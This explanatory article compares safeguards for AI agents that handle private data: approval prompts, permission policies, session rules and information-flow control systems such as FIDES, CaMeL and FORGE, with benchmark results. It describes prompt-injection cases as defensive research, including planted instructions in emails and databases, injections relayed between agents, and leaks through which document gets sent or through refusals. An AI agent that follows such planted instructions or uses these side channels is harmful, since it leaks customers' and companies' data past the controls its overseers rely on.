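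Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people decide better in advance, when no prompt is waiting. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and a second had an automated reviewer. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

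The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. They also blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked.

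In Yan's study, people who approved each action did slightly better than the automated reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than Anthropic's automated reviewer. One likely reason is that seven actions in 18 were excessive in Yan's simulated day, so people often had something to catch. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless prompts, which is closer to a manager's normal week.

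Better approval prompts should help somewhat. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of only the name of a familiar service. "Send Northfield's discount to Northgate" is much easier to judge than "Allow `send_email`?" If the gateway holds messages until the task ends, as Cordon does, the manager can also check ten quotes together instead of being interrupted ten times.

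### Planning to need fewer approvals

An agent can also plan its work so that it rarely has to ask the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent, Prudentia. Its tool descriptions include each tool's security policy, so the model can predict which calls will need approval. Prudentia keeps untrusted text hidden until the model requests it. Reading that text without the user's endorsement makes the whole context untrusted, and many actions then need approval. Before reading hidden text, the agent is supposed to justify the step and list the calls it plans to make next.

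Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text as trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. If the agent reads the email without this endorsement, the user has to approve each of the ten actions separately, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

They compared four agents on the AgentDojo benchmark. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential call. Basic-IFC labels data and asks only when a call would break the policy. FIDES, an existing system, can also hide untrusted text from the planning model. The table shows each agent's total approvals across the tasks it completed, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

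| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic-IFC | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in approvals came from tracking data, and planning added little with this model. Planning reduced approvals more with o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On a second benchmark, where the agent only had to comment on or upvote posts, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks can be done without reading any untrusted text, which is rarely true of answering email.

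These counts assume that the user approves every legitimate call and stops every planted one. Anthropic's testers were far less accurate. Fewer prompts may well make people more attentive, since the testers were more attentive early in a session, but endorsing an email also makes a mistake in a single answer matter more.

In the version of workflow A that begins with a customer's email, the manager would endorse the email once, and the agent could then look up the price and reply. If the manager overlooked a planted instruction in it, the agent could follow that instruction and send private data out without asking the manager again. Endorsement also would not stop an uncompromised agent from confusing Northgate with Northfield.

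Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar one-time decision that would let the user mark private data as no longer secret. They left it out and kept approval of each call for such data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. For example, the manager is happy for Northgate to see its own discount, but marking the discount as no longer secret would also let the agent send it to Northfield.

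### Few exceptions or permissive defaults

Companies can block everything the rule catches, with a few written exceptions, or let the agent act by default and have a person or model review what looks risky. Model Context Protocol describes a similar split among its users. Developers of autonomous agents think confirmations slow the agent down and prefer to isolate it from anything valuable, while large companies want more detailed labels to base their rules on.

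The case for strictness is that a disclosure can't be undone and both kinds of reviewer miss things. OpenAI advises against relying only on advisory checks, such as a reviewing model, where an effect must never happen automatically. Those who favour permissiveness argue that nobody can list every legitimate flow in advance, and that people work around a system that refuses too much. OpenAI warns that friction can push users towards less governed tools. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent started with permission checks switched off, which leaves less protection than either position intends.

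Strict blocking suits fixed, repetitive work and agents that run unattended. A nightly job that sends invoices needs one exception, and nobody is awake to answer a prompt. Strict blocking also suits payroll and medical records, where one leak can do more harm than many refusals. Permissive review suits varied work where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as work in a programmer's private repository that contains no customer data, by an agent that can't access any passwords.

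The same person may need automated review for some tasks and manual review for others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated review for all the code he writes, but goes back to checking each review himself when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf.

Anthropic's default is also a mixture. Its reviewer lets most actions through but should never approve certain ones, including sending code or secrets outside. To send them, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

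For the account manager, the written exception can cover ordinary quotes, and the gateway can refuse any email after a search that returns the whole customer list. The manager then only has to approve unusual cases, such as a customer who wants the quote sent to a new address. If there are only a few of these a week, the manager may read them carefully.

### Refusal logs and the growing list of exceptions

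A company is unlikely to get its exceptions right at the first attempt. Zhu and Wang's software has a "shadow" mode, in which the gateway records what it would have refused but lets it through. A few weeks of these records can show which legitimate flows the company forgot to allow. The gateway blocks nothing during that time, so shadow mode is safest with an agent that can't yet reach the most sensitive data.

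Each refusal should include a specific reason. Zhu and Wang use separate codes for an unclear request, an expired certificate, a tool that doesn't match the request and arguments that exceed it. The agent should ask the user about an unclear request, but if a call exceeds its limits, repeating it unchanged will fail again. OpenAI recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Its minimum log includes the user, the agent, the task, the action, the destination, the decision and the actual result. The log should omit or mask private content, which could otherwise leak from there too.

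An administrator can then group the refusals by source and destination. If forty refused emails in a month were quotes to the right customers, the exception for quotes is too narrow. If the refusals followed the use of a calculator, the calculator is mislabelled, and correcting the label is better than adding an exception. Frequency alone doesn't make a flow legitimate, because an attacker who sends the same planted message to a thousand inboxes also produces a thousand similar refusals. A leak that passed under an exception looks like a success in the log, so the administrator should also review a sample of the emails that exceptions let through.

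Approvals are a poor basis for new exceptions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission prompts. They conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. An "always allow" button treats approvals this way. The researchers also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, which would make the refusal log more informative.

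Exceptions tend to accumulate, and broad ones are the most convenient to write. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. It also found that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Automatic mode now ignores these broad rules and keeps the narrow ones.

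Expiry dates are a partial remedy, and OpenAI prefers time-limited permissions to permanent ones. As with labels, people complain when an exception is too strict but not when it is too lax, so it makes sense for exceptions to lapse unless their owners renew them.

Narrow exceptions can also combine into a broad one. Suppose one exception lets the agent copy a customer's order into an outside project folder that only the customer and the company can open, and another lets it share project folders with a delivery firm. Each exception is sensible on its own, but together they give the delivery firm the customer's order, including its prices. Whoever approves a new exception should therefore check whether its source is the destination of an existing exception, and whether its destination is the source of another.

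## Tracking the data instead of the session

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to add Northgate's renewal date to a follow-up task in the customer database. The assistant finds the date with `search_crm` and writes it with `update_crm`. Later in the same session, the manager asks it to email the company's public brochure to someone they met at a trade fair, and the session rule blocks the email. The rule applies to every message after a private read, even though anyone can download the brochure and it contains nothing from Northgate's record.

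Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks which data each outgoing call depends on. The company could use it instead of writing separate exceptions for brochures, price lists and directions to the office.

### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, from 2026, describes software that labels every piece of data the agent takes in. The software gives anything derived from that data a label at least as strict as those of its sources. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

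An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If the agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read its reply, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, both Alex and Marco could read the reply, and the agent could send it.

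Labels like these would catch the mix-up between Northgate and Northfield. Only the company and Northfield may read Northfield's discount, so the software blocks any attempt to send it to Northgate, whether the cause is an attacker or a mistake. Workflow A needs no exception, because Northgate may read its own discount. The labels must distinguish between the fields of a record, because Northgate mustn't see the internal note about the lowest price the company would accept.

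### Keeping private data out of the model's context

In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next. A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, and there is no reliable way to tell which parts it used. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each response the combined label of everything the model received. An ordinary agent then has one label for the whole conversation, which can only get stricter. After the agent has read Northgate's record, it again can't send the brochure to the contact from the trade fair, because the contact isn't among the record's permitted readers.

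According to Microsoft, the experimental version in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, keeps one context label and updates it after every tool result, so it is still a session record, but with better labels. The policy against the GitHub attack blocks a public post only if the context is both private and untrusted, so the agent can work freely within public repositories or within private ones.

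Costa and colleagues' own planner, FIDES, avoids the problem by hiding data from the model that chooses the tool calls. In the brochure session, it would work like this:

1. `search_crm` returns Northgate's record, whose label is stricter than the context's. FIDES stores the record in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the record and extracts the renewal date into another variable.
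3. The main model calls `update_crm` with that variable's name, and FIDES fills in the date.
4. When the manager asks for the brochure, the context still has its original label. Neither the decision to send nor the attachment depends on the record, so the email goes out.

Sometimes the main model needs information about the hidden text, for example whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. This answer carries at most one bit, too little to hold an attacker's instructions, and a policy may allow it into the main model's context. If the main model opens the full text instead, its context takes on the text's label.

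FIDES can enforce one policy that actions with consequences must come from a trusted context, and another that data may go only to people allowed to read it. In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack truly succeeded once they enforced the policies. Averaged over the four suites, an ordinary planner completed about 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with them, a lead of 8 percentage points that grew to 16 with the reasoning model o1.

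The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as reading a bill and paying whatever it says. In others, GPT-4o confused the names of the variables. The experiment hid only untrusted text in variables, not confidential data, so it doesn't measure how well FIDES would handle a record like Northgate's.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from data more strictly. Like FIDES, it builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent between a privileged model that plans and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. If the manager had asked for both jobs at once, the plan might be:

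```
record = search_crm("Northgate")
date = quarantined_model("Find the renewal date", record)
update_crm("Northgate", follow_up=date)
send_email(to=fair_contact, attachment=brochure)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. The last line uses neither `record` nor `date`, so a policy about private data wouldn't block it. A planted instruction in the record could corrupt the date, but it couldn't add a fifth line to the program.

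This design requires the planner to know the steps in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that it therefore can't handle tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data, such as "do what the customer asks in her email".

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) extends CaMeL with a mathematical model of such agents. In this model, changing untrusted data can't alter any value that the system treats as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues noticed that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement such as "resolve or escalate every open ticket before finishing". Their software checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs, and sends a faulty plan back for repair.

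*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies about who may read what, so these losses come only from separating planning from data.

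### FORGE's event graph

FIDES and CaMeL change how the agent works. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present, can be added to an existing agent. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, and draws an arrow from each event to any later one that it may have influenced. Before the agent acts, FORGE follows the arrows backwards from the proposed call and applies rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Their main example is a single line:

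```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside, is tainted by untrusted input, and carries a secret. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on such input, directly or through other events. Secrets spread through these dependencies in the same way. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, a planted document got the agent to send out top-secret files in all five trials, despite a prompt forbidding it. With a version of this rule in place, the agent sent no top-secret files and still delivered a harmless email in every trial.

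In the brochure session, `send_email` is an external send. It also counts as carrying a secret, although the brochure contains none, because FORGE treats each message from the model as depending on the entire history the model was given, which includes Northgate's record. But the agent has read only text written by the manager and the company's staff, so the call isn't tainted and FORGE allows it.

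FORGE allows the brochure email because the agent had read nothing from an outsider, but it hasn't shown that the email is independent of the record. If the agent had first opened an email from the contact asking for the brochure, the call would also be tainted, and FORGE would block it. For an agent with a single context, this rule gives the same results as a session rule that blocks a call only when the session contains both private data and untrusted content.

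The graph is more useful when there are several contexts. If a sub-agent that has never received Northgate's record emails the brochure, the graph has no arrow from the record to the email, so the email is allowed. Tracking the session as a whole would still block it.

### The comparison on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues also wrote a finer policy, which checks where each argument of a tool call came from. Once untrusted text has influenced the agent, the agent may send something only to a destination that appears in the user's request or another trusted source. The user must also have asked for the kind of action the agent is taking, such as a deletion, and usually for its particular target.

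They compared this provenance policy with FIDES's, running both in FORGE on AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent. They ran each configuration through five sweeps of 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked runs. All the figures below were measured with AgentDojo's own defence on, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, excluding fully blocked attacks |
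|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence alone | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| With a filter on the available tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| With FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

AgentDojo counts some blocked attempts as successes, and the last column corrects for this. In the few attacks that still succeeded under the two policies, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer, which FORGE doesn't check.

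The two policies are about equally secure, but the provenance policy lets the agent finish nearly twice as many benign tasks. FIDES's policy depends on the whole context, so once the agent has read one untrusted document, it can't take any action with consequences, even if the user dictated every detail. The provenance policy allows such an action if its destination and target are authorised. The agent also recovers from refusals more often under the provenance policy. It finished 36 of the 151 benign runs in which FORGE refused a call, compared with 10 of 287 under FIDES's policy.

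The 33.2% comes from the built-in agent, which puts every tool result straight into its context. It is not a score for FIDES, which would hide the untrusted results. In Costa and colleagues' tests, hiding them raised the completion rate under the same kind of policy. Kolluri and colleagues then improved on FIDES with Prudentia, which plans around the policies.

GPT-4o is also an old model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with no defence, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. They warn that these models may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them. With a current model, the reduction in successful attacks on this benchmark would be far smaller than in the table. The loss of useful work might also shrink, but some would remain, because a policy that forbids acting after reading a file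 stops even a more capable agent from doing so.

The policies also differ in which mistakes they catch. The table applies them to three emails. In the first two, the agent has read Northgate's record and the manager types the address of the contact from the fair. In the third, the agent has read nothing written by an outsider.

| Policy | Public brochure to the contact | The same, after the agent has read a stranger's email | Northfield's discount sent to Northgate by mistake |
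|---|---|---|---|
| Plain session rule | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| FORGE's rule on tainted secrets | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| FORGE's provenance policy | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Both FIDES policies, with private and untrusted text hidden | Allows | Allows | Refuses |

FORGE allows the mistaken quote because both of its policies check for an outsider's influence. Only the approach in the last row handles all three cases correctly, and it works only if the main model never needs to see the hidden text and someone has listed who can read each field.

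### The case for the coarser rule

An agent can leak private data through its choice of which public document to send. Suppose the company has a standard brochure and a premium one, both public, and an attacker gets the agent to send the premium one if Northgate's discount is above 20% and the standard one otherwise. The attacker then learns from the brochure whether the discount is above 20%. This one bit of information is no use for stealing a customer list, but one bit is enough to reveal whether two companies will merge.

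FIDES doesn't claim to prevent this. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that flows directly into a call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee as too restrictive because, like the session rule, it would forbid almost every publicly visible call after any private read. A company that can't tolerate even small leaks therefore still needs the session rule, unless it refuses the private read in the first place, as SAMOS does.

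Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for the messages that influenced a model's response, then generates the response again from those alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the model generated it without seeing the other messages, but the method takes extra computation. They left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

Data labels also need more software around the agent. To connect a new MCP server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. CaMeL also needs the structure of results described, because its planner writes code to handle results it hasn't seen. FORGE needs hooks wherever the agent calls a model or a tool, and its rules can't account for an influence if the arrow for it is missing. The session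 rule needs a label for each tool and a record of which labels have occurred.

Microsoft suggests a simpler approach based on the existing MCP hints. A tool marked as read-only and open-world, such as `get_webpage`, could run only if all its arguments are public. This suits web browsing much better than banning all such calls after the agent reads private data, but it relies on hints that may be missing or false.

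Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text as data, but the second put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

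Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the labels attached. It stopped every attack in their benchmark. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% with each agent protected separately. A session rule with one record for all three agents would also have stopped the email. It would have allowed the message to Julie, provided the company counted its Slack workspace as inside the boundary.

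The session rule's greatest advantage is probably that it is easy to audit. An administrator can check a refusal by looking at a list of labels. A provenance policy contains many rules, and some interact in surprising ways. Palumbo and colleagues wanted to let an agent delete "the largest file" when the user asked, so their policy identifies the largest file from a folder listing. But if the agent deletes that file and lists the folder again, another file is now the largest, and the same request seems to authorise deleting that one too. They had to add a second rule to prevent this.

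Having a language model write the rules doesn't remove the difficulty. In the same work, a model translated an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. All five versions matched a model judge's verdicts on every decision it reviewed during development. On new tasks, two versions did as well as the handwritten policy, while the worst failed one cancellation task in all five trials. The reviewed decisions included no cancellation that should have been allowed, so a much too strict rule had looked correct.

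### What a refusal reveals

Neither approach fully accounts for what an agent learns when a call is refused. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) shows that a refusal can reveal information, for example that a certain record exists or is sensitive, and that the agent can pass this on in a later message. Data labels miss this leak because the blocked call returned no data to label. The session rule can miss it too, because a refused call adds nothing to the session record.

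Chinaei's prototype records refusals as events and treats the next call as possibly influenced by them. It blocked the leak in a hand-built scenario, one of three in the study, but he didn't run it on a standard benchmark. The prototype can block harmless calls that follow a refusal and miss leaks that come several steps after one.

Giving a specific reason for each refusal, as advised, also helps a hijacked agent work out what the company is protecting. A reasonable compromise is to put the full reason in the administrator's log and tell the agent only what it needs to continue, using the same wording whether or not a forbidden record exists.

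### Choosing between them and using both

The session rule is the better choice for an agent that a company has bought and can't modify, as long as every tool call passes through a gateway. It also suits short sessions with one purpose, and work in which the agent rarely needs to contact anyone after reading private data. Data tracking loses much of its advantage if the model has to read the private text itself, for example to draft a reply to a complaint, because everything the model writes afterwards gets the same label as that text.

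Tracking the data is worth the effort when one session mixes private and public work and the company already knows who may read what. Email and shared documents come with lists of readers, but a folder of old notes usually doesn't. The company also needs to control the agent's software and have tools that return structured results, so that it can hide one field and show another. The account manager's job meets most of these conditions, since customer records have fields and each record belongs to a known customer.

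The two approaches also work well together, most simply by changing what counts as retrieval. If `search_crm` puts its result in a hidden variable, the gateway doesn't add the retrieval label to the session's record until private text enters the main model's context. The agent can then send the brochure under the ordinary session rule. The gateway still has to check the variables that the agent puts into outgoing calls, because otherwise the agent could email the whole customer list without the list entering that context.

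Data labels can also justify an exception to the session rule. When the rule would block an email, the gateway can check whether every recipient may read all the data that went into it. If so, the gateway lets the email through. If some of the data has no label, or the software lost track of it, the email stays blocked until a person approves the call. The quote to Northgate would pass this check, but an email based on an old unlabelled spreadsheet would need approval.

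In that arrangement, a wrong data label can allow a leak that the session rule would have blocked. To protect payroll or merger plans, a company can require both checks to pass, so that a leak happens only if both fail. The agent will then once again refuse to send the brochure after reading a salary, and the manager will have to start a new session to send it.
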